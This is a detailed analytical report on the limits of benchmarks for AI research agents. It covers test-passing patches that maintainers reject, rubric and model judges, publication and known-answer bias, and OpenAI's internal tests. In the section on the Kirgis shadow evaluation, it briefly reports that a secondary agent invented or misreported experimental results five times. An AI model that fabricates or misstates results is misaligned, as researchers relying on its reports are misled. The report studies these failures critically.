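In ResearchGym, an agent using GPT-5 attempted five tasks three times each and beat the older methods in one of the 15 runs. That run was on explaining time series, and the agent also beat the paper's own method. Even if the 15 runs were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be between almost zero and about 30%. The agent often had trouble finishing its experiments, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

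Some of these failures involved skills from the Run phase of Epoch AI's task list. One agent checked a training log at least six times over about eight hours and noticed that it had stopped changing. The agent decided that the computer was probably delaying the output, but the training had crashed. In InnovatorBench, an agent started a job on one GPU, forgot about it, and later launched a training run that needed every GPU on the machine, which failed because it ran out of memory. Engineers do this kind of monitoring on a larger scale when they run jobs on clusters, and most of the other benchmarks rarely test it.

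Agents also left most of InnovatorBench's time limits unused. Claude Sonnet 4 worked for 5.1 hours on average and GPT-5 for 2.9. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best average score, 24.0, while the paper's own solution scores about 80. When Wu and colleagues gave it hints that explained the paper's solution, its average fell to 13.9, though it improved on designing rewards and loss functions (the formulas that training minimises).

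Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent implemented the solutions it was given less reliably than simpler ones of its own. This is plausible, but two tasks account for about two-thirds of the drop in scores. On one, which involves predicting people's changing mental states, the score fell from 86 to 5. Repeated runs would show how much of the drop was due to chance.

*AIRA_2* (2026) reports that its agent beat the best recorded result on 11 of the 20 tasks in AIRS-Bench. The agent usually had up to 24 hours on an H200 for each task. Only six of the 11 results were clean, meaning that the agent had trained its models from scratch without outside data. The paper warns that an overall score doesn't show whether an improvement came from a better method or from contamination.

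### Peer review and recent papers

Benchmark builders who use award-level papers rely on reviewers' judgement that the question was interesting and the method sound. Starace and colleagues also wanted papers representative of current AI research. Garikaparthi and colleagues add that each paper provides an expert's result to compare with the agent's. Before using a paper, they put the original method back into the repository and got close to the published scores. This check is valuable because reviewers seldom rerun experiments.

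Reviewers reward novelty and don't judge whether a method would be useful to a company. Papers also mostly report ideas that worked, so an agent can usually assume the problem it receives has a solution.

Using recent papers reduces the risk of contamination, because a model can't have been trained on a method that appeared after its training data ended. Garikaparthi and colleagues chose papers from 2025 for this reason. The protection is temporary, because each new model is trained on more recent text. A 2025 paper that was new to GPT-5 may well be in the training data of a model released in 2026. The protection can also be weaker than a paper's conference date suggests, because conference papers often circulate online months before the conference.

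Memorisation is a worse problem for PaperBench because almost all of its papers have public code. Starace and colleagues thought in 2025 that this probably didn't affect the models they tested but might affect later ones. They also noted that the original repositories often don't reproduce the whole paper, so memorising one may not be enough to complete the task.

Replacing old papers with new ones would restore the protection, but each PaperBench rubric takes weeks to write and requires an author's help. Benchmarks that reuse a paper's own metric are easier to update, but they exclude work whose main result is an explanation or a proof.

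## Automatic grading and the work it leaves out

Kaggle competitions, pull requests, expert-written tasks and published papers go through different filters, but for nearly all of them the benchmark builder has to be able to score the result. MLE-bench required a metric that a program could compute locally, SWE-bench a test that went from failing to passing, and PaperBench a rubric for each paper.

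Requiring automatic grading creates coverage gaps by excluding some kinds of work entirely. Benchmarks include other work but grade only part of what matters, so an agent can score well without finishing the job. In the notation used earlier, b is zero for the excluded work, and p is larger than q for the partly graded work.

### Decisions without an answer key

Deciding whether to stop a large training run, like deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe, is hard to grade because nobody sees the outcome of the option not taken. Nobody learns how a stopped run would have ended. Even if a run continues and recovers, continuing may have been the wrong decision, because the GPUs could have done something more useful. A benchmark builder could use the log of a finished run to test whether an agent predicts the outcome, but this would leave out every run that somebody stopped.

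Choosing a research direction is even harder to grade, because the results may take months and the company rarely pursues the alternatives far enough to compare them. Reviewing a colleague's results can be graded if the benchmark's builder plants an error, as in AARRI-Bench's manuscript with made-up numbers. The grader can then check whether the agent found that error, but not whether its other comments were useful or whether it would notice a problem nobody had planted.

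Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, argue that repeatedly improving a score can't teach an agent to make choices such as selecting hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising that an approach has failed. They also admit that they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research rather than work on well-specified objectives. If most of it consists of lowering a loss or speeding up a kernel, limiting benchmarks to automatically graded tasks matters less than they suggest. In Epoch AI's task list, the hardest work to grade is mostly in the Decide and Analyze phases.

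### Patches that pass the tests

Software engineering provides the best measurements of work that automatic grading scores only in part, because maintainers routinely decide whether a patch is good enough to merge. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source repositories. The original programmers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each. The agent could not see the programmers' tests, and it passed all the tests for an issue in 38% of its runs. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches by hand and judged that none was ready to merge.

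Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make each of the four ready, about a third of the time the original work took.

Four patches are too few to estimate how often test-passing patches are ready to merge. Even if half were, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of the four was. The reviewers were also METR's own researchers, not the projects' maintainers. David Rein of METR advised readers not to take the absolute numbers too seriously.

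In March 2026 METR published a larger study, in which four maintainers from the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 issues in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes, without being told who had written it. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, since the agents hadn't been told to write any.

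The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these, so a rejection doesn't always mean that a patch is bad. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If a is the share of issues for which a model's patch passes the tests, and m the share for which a maintainer also accepts it, the adjusted gap is

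a − m / 0.68.

Averaged over the five models, the gap between the test pass rate and the adjusted acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests for about 58% of issues and had a patch accepted for about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The standard error doesn't account for uncertainty in the 68% figure, which comes from only 47 patches and has its own standard error of about 7 points. A shift of up to 7 points either way would leave the gap between about 20 and 27 points, which is still large.

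Maintainers rejected some patches that passed the tests because the code was poorly written, broke other code or didn't fix the problem. They accepted nearly the same share of patches from Claude Opus 4 as from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Opus 4's patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. The gap between the share of patches that passed the tests and the share maintainers accepted was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, the only machine learning library, and 43.1 for pytest.

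The grader also affects estimates of time horizons. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% time horizon on these issues was about 50 minutes when graded by the tests and about 8 minutes when graded by the maintainers' decisions. METR considers the direction of this difference reliable but the exact values unstable, because most of the issues are similar in length. It found only weak evidence that the gap was widening over time.

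METR doesn't claim that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems, and models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5 may do better. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches.

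METR probably overstated the gap by assuming that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. In a small check, the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of 27 issues. But OpenAI's audit found faulty tests or descriptions in at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified, so maintainers might have accepted some of the patches that failed.

A maintainer's approval is also an incomplete standard. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 performance fixes by coding agents that maintainers had merged. Nine gave no significant improvement or made performance worse, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. For work on speed, which is common at AI companies, automatic measurement can therefore catch failures that reviewers miss.

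### Two counts of missing work

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) compares agent benchmarks with the US economy. It covers 43 benchmarks, including MLE-bench and CORE-Bench, with 72,342 tasks in total. GPT-5 matched a sample of 10,288 tasks to the occupations and skills in O\*NET. The tasks were concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the tasks involved management, although 88% of management work is digital.

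Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to benchmark builders preferring areas where they can easily write instructions and verify results. Their explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure how easy the tasks in each area are to grade. Many benchmark builders are programmers, who might have started with programming even if its tasks were no easier to grade.

Nearly all frontier AI work counts as computing, so the occupation figures are of little use for describing it. The skill figures are more informative. MLE-bench covered eight of the 41 detailed skills (19.5%), and CORE-Bench covered two. Very few tasks across the 43 benchmarks involved interacting with other people.

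Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, looked for difficulties that come from working in an organisation. In one example, an employee has to establish colleagues' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the information may be spread across a handbook, a merger agreement and several people, and some of it may conflict. Adding the attention variant described earlier to a company's codebase is difficult partly for similar reasons, because it involves several teams.

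Barres and colleagues defined six conditions of this kind: dependence on other tasks, the distribution of information, authority, timing, conflicting interests and changing circumstances. They had Claude Opus 5.5 read the papers behind 522 prominent benchmarks. Only 118 (23%) claimed to include any of the six. Of the 66 that included the information condition, four had information held by colleagues. The share claiming at least one condition rose from one of 49 benchmarks (2%) published before 2023 to 42 of 129 (33%) published in 2026.

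Two of the four authors work at Mercor, which sells evaluation data and could profit from demand for more elaborate benchmarks. The count also relies on papers' descriptions, so it may miss conditions present in the tasks. In a separate group of 523 conference benchmarks that looked organisational or used games, 77% were described as having at least one of the conditions, so such benchmarks exist but seldom become prominent. Neither count is specific to AI research, and neither can provide the weights w for frontier AI work.

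### Rubrics for code

A rubric can check for things that tests miss, such as whether a patch makes unrelated changes. PaperBench's rubrics took weeks to write, but a language model can now write one much more cheaply. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had an agent explore each repository and list what a correct patch should do, weighting each item from 1 to 3. A second model then read the patch without running it and marked each item as met or unmet. The median cost was $0.25 to write a rubric and half a cent to judge a patch.

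The rubric-based scoring method was tested on 7,291 patches from SWE-bench Verified. Patches that passed the tests scored higher than failing patches for the same issue about 83% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. Individual scores were less dependable. Of the failing patches, 17.9% scored at least as high as the average passing patch, and 9.4% of the original human patches scored below 0.5 out of 1. Writing a new rubric for the same issue changed scores about four times as much as rescoring with the same rubric.

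Gerek and colleagues, who work at the software vendor Faros AI, say they have validated only the ordering of patches. That validation is also limited because it used the tests as the standard, while the main reason to want a rubric is to grade what tests leave out. The items about unrelated changes, weakened tests and similar damage separated passing from failing patches only slightly better than chance (58%). This could mean that the model judged these items badly, or that it judged them well and the tests don't measure them. Comparing the scores with maintainers' decisions would help settle this.

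### Model judges of research quality

Research plans and papers have no test suite, so researchers usually check a model that grades them by measuring how often it agrees with experts. When the model picks the better of two pieces of work, agreement is typically around 70–75%. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5 agreed with the majority of three experts in 75.3% of comparisons between research plans. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), two model judges agreed with experts 76.7% of the time on a proposal's likely impact and about 72% of the time on its originality.

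These figures sound better than they are, because two graders who chose at random would often agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

GPT-5's kappa was 0.44, meaning that its agreement with the experts was 44% of the way from chance to perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the experts almost as often (73.9%), but its kappa was only 0.27. The judges in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* agreed with the experts 78–84% of the time on whether a plan addressed its requirements, but only 50–66% of the time on how clear its execution was. They were therefore least reliable on the kind of question where a builder would most want a substitute for tests.

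Some of the disagreement arises because experts disagree with one another. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five people with relevant training judged each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The model judge matched 68% of their individual verdicts, more often than they matched one another, and agreed with the majority on eight of the ten pairs.

*IdeaScientist* (2026) compares the scores that models and two experts gave to 50 research proposals. The experts' scores had a correlation of 0.56 with each other, and those of the best three models had correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 with the experts' average. The paper treats the two results as comparable, but an average is less noisy than one person's scores and so easier to match. A third expert who agreed with each of the first two equally well would have an expected correlation with their average of

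0.56 / √((1 + 0.56) / 2) ≈ 0.63.

The best models fell slightly short of this, though with only 50 proposals the difference could be due to chance.

Consistent bias is a worse problem than disagreement. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human-written literature reviews above AI-written ones. A model judge rated the human reviews 310 overall and GPT-5.2's 2,490, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The judge was moderately good at assessing whether a review covered the expected papers. A benchmark that used this judge to compare agents with people could reach the opposite conclusion from the experts.

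### Experts as graders

Kirgis and colleagues gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. It had GPUs, six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. An author of each original paper, who knew the research question well, then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would. One received 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections, although the agent had done all the engineering.

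The authors knew that an agent had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But they could judge the work in detail because they had spent months on the same question. Ordinary reviewers have less time and often less expertise. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues report that about half the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

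Expert grading is slow and expensive. Each review took an expert days, so the study covered only two papers. AI reviewers would be cheaper, and they raised many of the same objections as the authors. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, though one outside tool did for early drafts. Since both papers deserved rejection, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would recognise a good paper.

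### The case for strict criteria

Benchmark builders have good reason to avoid vague criteria. If two graders can reasonably disagree about whether a result is a useful contribution, an agent's score depends partly on who grades it. Suppose a grader misjudges a share e of submissions and is equally likely to err on good and bad ones. By the same arithmetic as for PaperBench's judge, an agent whose true success rate is a will appear to succeed at a rate of e + (1 − 2e)a, so the measured difference between two agents is only 1 − 2e times the true difference. If the grader is wrong a quarter of the time, a true difference of 10 points looks like 5. A builder then needs about four times as many tasks to detect it, and tasks that need expert graders are the hardest to add.

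A test with strict criteria can still consistently measure the wrong thing. If maintainers reviewed a sample of 50 patches, their acceptance rate would have a standard error of about 6 points, far less than the unadjusted 35-point gap between their decisions and the tests. Fifty human reviews would therefore be more useful than thousands of test results for estimating how much finished work an agent can deliver.

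Tests are a better choice for deciding which of two agents is stronger, provided they overstate both agents' abilities by similar amounts. METR agrees that benchmarks are useful for comparing models, but the overstatement can differ between them. METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Claude models on code quality, and GPT-5's test scores didn't reflect this weakness.

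## Tasks with known answers and research without them

Benchmark builders usually take tasks from work that succeeded, such as a paper with a reported improvement, a merged pull request, or a Kaggle competition in which some team reached a medal-winning score. An agent that receives such a task can assume that a solution exists, and the instructions often indicate roughly where to look. Known-answer bias is the distortion that arises when every task comes from work already known to have succeeded. Researchers who try a new idea don't know whether it will work, and much of their job is finding out which ideas fail.

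### How much to trust a result

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of the ideas a research group tries would improve its model. The group's experiments detect 80% of the ideas that work and show a false improvement for 10% of the ideas that don't. Out of 1,000 ideas, 100 work, and the experiments detect 80 of them. The experiments also show an improvement for 90 of the 900 ideas that don't work. So only 80 of the 170 positive results, or 47%, are correct.

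In general, if a share π of ideas work, and experiments give a positive result for a share s of working ideas and a share f of useless ones, then a positive result is right with probability

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f).

A task built from a published success has a much higher π. Some benchmark builders, including Garikaparthi and colleagues, also reproduce the paper's result before building a task from it. The right-hand column below shows the case where 95% of the ideas in such tasks work and the experiments are as unreliable as before.

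| Chance that the idea works | Research group | Task from a published success |
|---|---|---|
| Before any experiment | 10% | 95% |
| After one positive result | 47% | 99% |
| After two positive results | 88% | 99.9% |
| After one negative result | 2% | 81% |

An agent that accepted every positive result would be wrong about half the time in the research group but less than 1% of the time on the benchmark. Accepting only ideas that succeeded twice would lower its benchmark score, because it would accept 64% of the working ideas instead of 80% and there would be almost no false results to filter out. In the research group, the same rule would cut the number of false improvements from 90 to 9.

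After a negative result on the benchmark, the agent should look for a mistake in its code and try again, because the idea probably still works. The research group should usually respond to a negative result by dropping the idea and testing another.

Repeating an experiment protects only against chance errors. If test data had leaked into the training set, the second run would show the same false improvement as the first.

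A false-positive rate of 10% is plausible for small training runs. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the same 100-million-parameter language model three times, changing only the random seed. Its scores in bits per byte, which measure how badly a model predicts text, had a standard deviation of 0.0054. If a researcher ran the old and new recipes once each and accepted any improvement above 0.01, a useless change would pass about 10% of the time. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but improvements of about 0.01 bits per byte are common in research on small models.

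The share of ideas that work can be lower than 10%. Fortune (2026) reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try to speed up the training of a small language model. In two days, the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, or about 3%. Together, the 20 changes sped up the training of a somewhat larger model by 11%, so at least some of them were real. The false-positive rate must have been well below 10%, since a 10% rate would have produced about 70 false improvements.

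### Unpublished failures

Machine learning papers rarely report that a method failed. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) searched for every article that compared machine learning with a standard numerical method on speed in solving equations from fluid mechanics. Of the 82 articles they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, four claimed that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

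McGreivy and Hakim judged that 60 of the 76 favourable articles (79%) had compared the new method with a weak baseline. Some authors compared the speed of an approximate neural network with that of a highly accurate standard solver, although the solver would also run faster at lower accuracy. Others used an inefficient standard method as the baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the standard method won seven. They didn't choose the ten at random, and the review covers only one field, so neither figure applies to machine learning as a whole.

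An agent that faithfully replicated one of those 60 articles would also replicate its unfair comparison. On a benchmark scored by agreement with the article, that agent would get full marks, while an agent that noticed the problem and used a better baseline might lose points.

Other sciences have a similar bias. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 4,600 papers in which the share of positive results peaked at 88.6% in 2005. It also cites a comparison in psychology, where 96% of 152 ordinary papers had positive results but only 44% of 71 registered reports did. Journals agree to publish a registered report before anyone knows the result. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, so publication bias may not explain the whole difference.

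Selection can also inflate published improvements. *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science* (2024) examines why studies with more data tend to report lower accuracy, when more data should improve it. It attributes this to overfitting and to researchers being more likely to publish models that appear accurate, both of which matter most when samples are small. A benchmark that requires an agent to match the score from one of these small studies may set a target the method can't reliably reach.

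Researchers have few places to publish failures. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a NeurIPS workshop for unexpected negative results and an online journal that had seen little recent activity. Marin is unusual in keeping a public record of its failed experiments.

Even a published success may be hard to repeat. Salunkhe and colleagues cite an effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. Missing details probably caused many of the failures, so the failures don't show that a third of the results were false. Salunkhe and colleagues also note that CORE-Bench excluded irreproducible papers as unnecessary, so its agents never have to recognise a result that can't be reproduced.

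Some benchmarks in the social sciences do test this skill. *ReplicatorBench* (2026) includes both claims that people had replicated and claims they had tried and failed to replicate. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents judge whether a paper's results are reproducible. The best of three existing agents was right 21.4% of the time, and an agent designed for the benchmark reached 36.6%. Newer agents may do much better.

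### Predicting which idea will do better

Another way to test research judgement is to ask for a prediction before the result is known. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave language models summaries of two ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules. Each pair of ideas was compared on at least three tests, and the model had to predict which idea would win more of them. Both ideas in a pair came from the results of one conference paper. People checked the 1,585 test pairs, and at least one idea in each pair appeared after the models' training data ended.

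OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time even when it could search older papers. After Wen and colleagues trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs, its accuracy rose to 77.0%. They asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if the model changed its choice. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25% under this rule, so the untrained model may have known more than a reader would infer from its 51.9% score.

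They also recruited 25 experts, five for each of five topics in language processing. A majority vote of the experts was right on 48.9% of 45 difficult pairs and the trained system on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. The experts spent about nine minutes on each prediction, far less than a researcher would normally spend before starting a project.

Pairs of ideas taken from published papers can have the same biases as the papers. One idea is often the authors' own method and the other a baseline they hoped to beat, so a model could learn which methods authors report as winners. Wen and colleagues found that the system did about equally well whether the newer or the older idea had won, which rules out a simple preference for new ideas. But this check can't correct a label that is wrong because the authors used a weak baseline. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through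 Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small trained models could match or beat frontier models at a similar task, but it took its labels from public leaderboards and has the same limitation.

A smaller test by Wen and colleagues avoids this problem. They used 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had implemented for another study, whether or not the ideas turned out well. Implementing each idea took an average of 103 hours. The system correctly predicted 63.6% of 33 comparisons between a new idea and its baseline. The standard error is about 8 points, so this is only weak evidence that the system did better than chance. If most of the new ideas failed, always choosing the baseline could have done as well.

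*AI Research Preference Models*, published in August 2026 by researchers at Meta and two British universities, tests language models on 1,000 pairs of programs from agents' earlier attempts at 40 machine learning tasks. The pairs include failed attempts. For each pair, a model reads both programs and the scores of previous attempts, then predicts which program will lead to the better result after further development. Individual models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were right 65–67% of the time, and a combination of the three reached 69%, compared with 50% for guessing.

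Small trial runs helped much more than combining models. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when an agent could spend five minutes testing simplified versions of the programs on a GPU, and to 84.0% with four hours. Trials on the full dataset predicted better than trials on part of it. Removing the learning-rate schedule made the predictions worse, because some of the programs depended on it. A shortened experiment can therefore mislead an agent even on tasks that fit on one GPU.

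The researchers then used the predictions to guide an agent through 20 tasks from AIRS-Bench, with 24 hours on one GPU for each. At each step, the agent wrote 15 programs and ran the one predicted to do best. The average score was 0.684 with random choices, 0.711 with predictions from reading alone and 0.729 with five-minute trials. Running every program and choosing the best, without counting the extra time, gave 0.748. The five-minute trials therefore achieved about 70% of the possible gain over random choice, an improvement that was only just statistically significant.

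Wang and colleagues studied a larger collection of 2,653 experiment records, including changes that made the model worse. The experiments tested changes to training methods and to software for running finished models, and took about 172,000 hours on H100 GPUs. Claude Opus 5 was asked to predict the effects of new changes. Across five setups, its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.51 with the actual effects, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation rose to 0.77 when Claude could read records of earlier experiments in the same setup.

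For experiments on one small language model, the records helped Opus 5 far more than extra reasoning did. Raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased the correlation from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting increased it to 0.89. Wang and colleagues recommend keeping records of experiments that bring no improvement. AI companies presumably have much larger private archives, and an agent with access to one might judge new ideas better than it could on a public benchmark. But most of the pretraining experiments used models with under 200 million parameters, so the benefit at frontier scale is unknown.

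These studies test how well a model chooses experiments, which affects how much its results can be trusted. In the invented research group, if a predictor raised the share of working ideas from 10% to 30%, positive results would be right 77% of the time. But none of these studies tests whether an agent questions an experiment that seems to succeed.

### Two unpublished research questions

The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives a fuller picture of how agents handle doubtful results. They used a method they call a shadow evaluation, in which an agent wrote papers on two unpublished questions and the original authors rejected the papers. The original authors wrote the questions without suggesting promising approaches, and helped set the budgets.

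One question, from a team including researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether people can separate a language model's personality into traits and control each one by changing the model's weights. The other, from a team including researchers at the University of Toronto, was how to design an alarm for a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The alarm should go off when new data make the model less accurate, but not when the data change harmlessly.

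Both authors found the agents' initial ideas reasonable and similar to their own. The agents searched the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues had to work around a fault in the agent software, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

On the personality question, the agent had planned to spend 36–48 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from a quick test of one method, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after about five hours. A later comparison with a rival method overturned the paper's main claim. The reviewer, David Africa, found the choice of experiments bizarre and thought the results reflected choices made after the fact. The agent had picked the traits by hand, and its training dataset was small and poorly justified.

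On the alarm question, the agent made the opposite mistake. It rejected six approaches within 14 hours, mostly after small tests on artificial changes to the data. It had 110 hours left but never resumed looking for a working alarm based on the model's internal signals. Instead it wrote a paper arguing that such signals offered no advantage. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since the failure of a few signals doesn't show that the others would fail too.

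Weak tests can lead an agent to discard ideas that work. Suppose, for illustration, that each of six ideas has a 30% chance of working, and that a small experiment detects a working idea only 30% of the time, with 10% false positives. After a negative result, each idea still has a 25% chance of working. If the agent discards all six after negative results, and the ideas are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one of them works. In a task based on a published score, the agent would have known that a better result was possible.

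Feedback from AI reviewers didn't lead either agent to start again. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims until the papers were accurate but not very interesting. Both used less than half of their $3,000 budget for running the model. They also exceeded the conference's page limit, although Kirgis and colleagues had given them strict limits.

Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented experiments in the agents' final papers, and the agents dropped attractive claims when later tests contradicted them. In five cases, a secondary agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught the error each time. The agents could therefore question individual results, but they were much worse at judging when the whole approach was wrong.

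Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software. The model found a real dataset with naturally changing data, which was an improvement. But it spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for a large test of its chosen solution. It too reached a negative finding from experiments that were too small.

Two questions are far too few to estimate a success rate. Before the experiments, 12 collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance of at least a weak acceptance. If that were the true rate, both papers would fail 49% of the time. The original authors also had months to work and used far more GPU time. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had no worthwhile answer, which may have encouraged the negative-results paper. The software fault forced one agent to restart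 its session 14 times and the other five times, and each restart lost some of the agent's working memory.

Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some members of their core team were already known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves into runaway superintelligence. They released most of the reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, and models released since the study may do better.

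A shadow evaluation also has some bias toward questions with known answers. The agent can't look up the answer, but human researchers had already learned enough from each question to write a paper. A fairer sample would include questions that researchers abandoned, and a company could supply some from problems it ran into in its own work. Grading these would be difficult because there may be nobody who knows whether a good answer exists.

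### Known answers in lab work

Known-answer bias matters less if much of the work at AI companies also has known answers. A company that adopts grouped-query attention knows that the method works in other models. An engineer who rewrites a kernel for a new chip knows what output the kernel should produce. In such cases, an agent is right to assume that a solution exists and to keep debugging after a failure, so tasks built from past successes represent this kind of work fairly in this respect.

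Companies may also be giving agents mainly this kind of work. According to Salunkhe and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their researchers increasingly let agents run experiments, while the researchers themselves decide which results to trust. Kirgis and colleagues accept that AI could speed up research without automating work on open-ended questions like theirs. The agent's engineering success in their study supports this, as does an earlier experiment in which a similar agent built and released an iPhone app.

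The strength of the reply depends on the share of lab work that has known answers, which nobody appears to have measured. Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of tasks with known answers and 10% of the others. It would succeed at 58% of all tasks if 80% of them had known answers, but at only 28% if 30% did.

Correctly reimplementing a known method also doesn't show whether it will help in a new setting. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues changed Muon, an algorithm that updates a model's parameters during training. Similar changes had mostly helped in other setups, and a statistical method based on those results predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. But the training recipe in this experiment already used Muon, and the change made the model's score 0.036 worse.

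## Tasks drawn from inside the labs in 2025 and 2026

AI companies can sample frontier AI work directly, because they have the code and logs and employ the people who did the work. OpenAI has turned some of its past work into tests for its models. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also published figures on the work agents were doing for their researchers.

### Two tests from OpenAI's past work

OpenAI reports these tests in its system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) covers two of them. In one, OpenAI PRs, the agent has to reproduce a pull request written by an OpenAI employee. As in SWE-bench, it starts from the code as it was before the change, and hidden tests grade the result. People wrote the prompts, hidden tests and hints for OpenAI PRs, so a pull request that had no tests of its own could qualify.

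OpenAI-Proof Q&A consists of 20 problems that each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. Some affected the outcome of large training runs or launches. The agent receives the code and records from the original work and has to explain what went wrong, such as a subtle bug or an unexpected drop in performance. The problems are called "OpenAI-Proof" because each took a team at OpenAI more than a day to solve. OpenAI scores one attempt per problem but doesn't describe how it judges the explanations.

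Both tests draw tasks from the target population, but neither set is a random sample. Employees had already finished the work behind every pull request, so those tasks have a known-answer bias. The 20 problems had each held up a whole team. An agent's success rate on typical work at OpenAI probably lies between its scores on the two tests, which were very far apart.

### Scores up to GPT-6 Astra

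The cards also include results on 30 of the Kaggle competitions in MLE-bench. OpenAI gives many of its scores only in charts, so the table combines numbers with the company's own comparisons. The table draws on the December 2025 card and on OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Two of GPT-5.5's scores come from the blogger thezvi's *GPT 5.5*.

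| Model | Internal pull requests | OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Internal debugging | MLE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Same as GPT-5.2 Thinking | 8.33% | Not reported | Below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Slightly above earlier models | Below 8.33% | Not reported | Well above earlier models |
| GPT-5.5 | Slightly above earlier models | 1.7% | 50.5% | 37%, up from 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Test dropped | Test dropped | Above GPT-5.5 | Revised version |
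| GPT-6 Astra | Test dropped | Test dropped | 78.05% | Revised version |

The December 2025 card also reports results on ten of the papers in PaperBench. GPT-5.2-Codex had the best replication score of any OpenAI model at the time, but it did worse than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on Kaggle competitions and no better than earlier models on either internal test. The later cards omit PaperBench.

The 1.7% is consistent with the text of the GPT-5.5 card, in which OpenAI names GPT-5.3-Codex as the best of three models, at 5.8%. But little can be concluded from the drop from 5.8% to 1.7%. One attempt at each of the 20 questions could only give a multiple of 5%, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs. The three known scores would fit six runs, with 10, 7 and 2 correct answers out of 120. In that case, the drop amounts to five answers, which could all come from a single question that GPT-5.3-Codex usually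 got right and GPT-5.5 always got wrong.

OpenAI dropped the test with GPT-5.6, explaining that some of the problems had turned out to be unsolvable under the test conditions. The low scores were therefore partly due to flaws in the test, though probably not entirely. Even if half of the questions had been impossible, GPT-5.2-Codex would have answered only about 17% of the others.

The pull request test had the opposite problem. OpenAI had replaced OpenAI PRs with Monorepo-Bench, a similar test that uses a large internal repository, and then dropped Monorepo-Bench because scores were approaching the ceiling. By mid-2026, agents could evidently make many well-specified changes to a large private codebase. Private, mature code is therefore less of an obstacle than the comparison with academic code might suggest, at least when a person has described the change and written the tests.

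### Debugging and the newer tests

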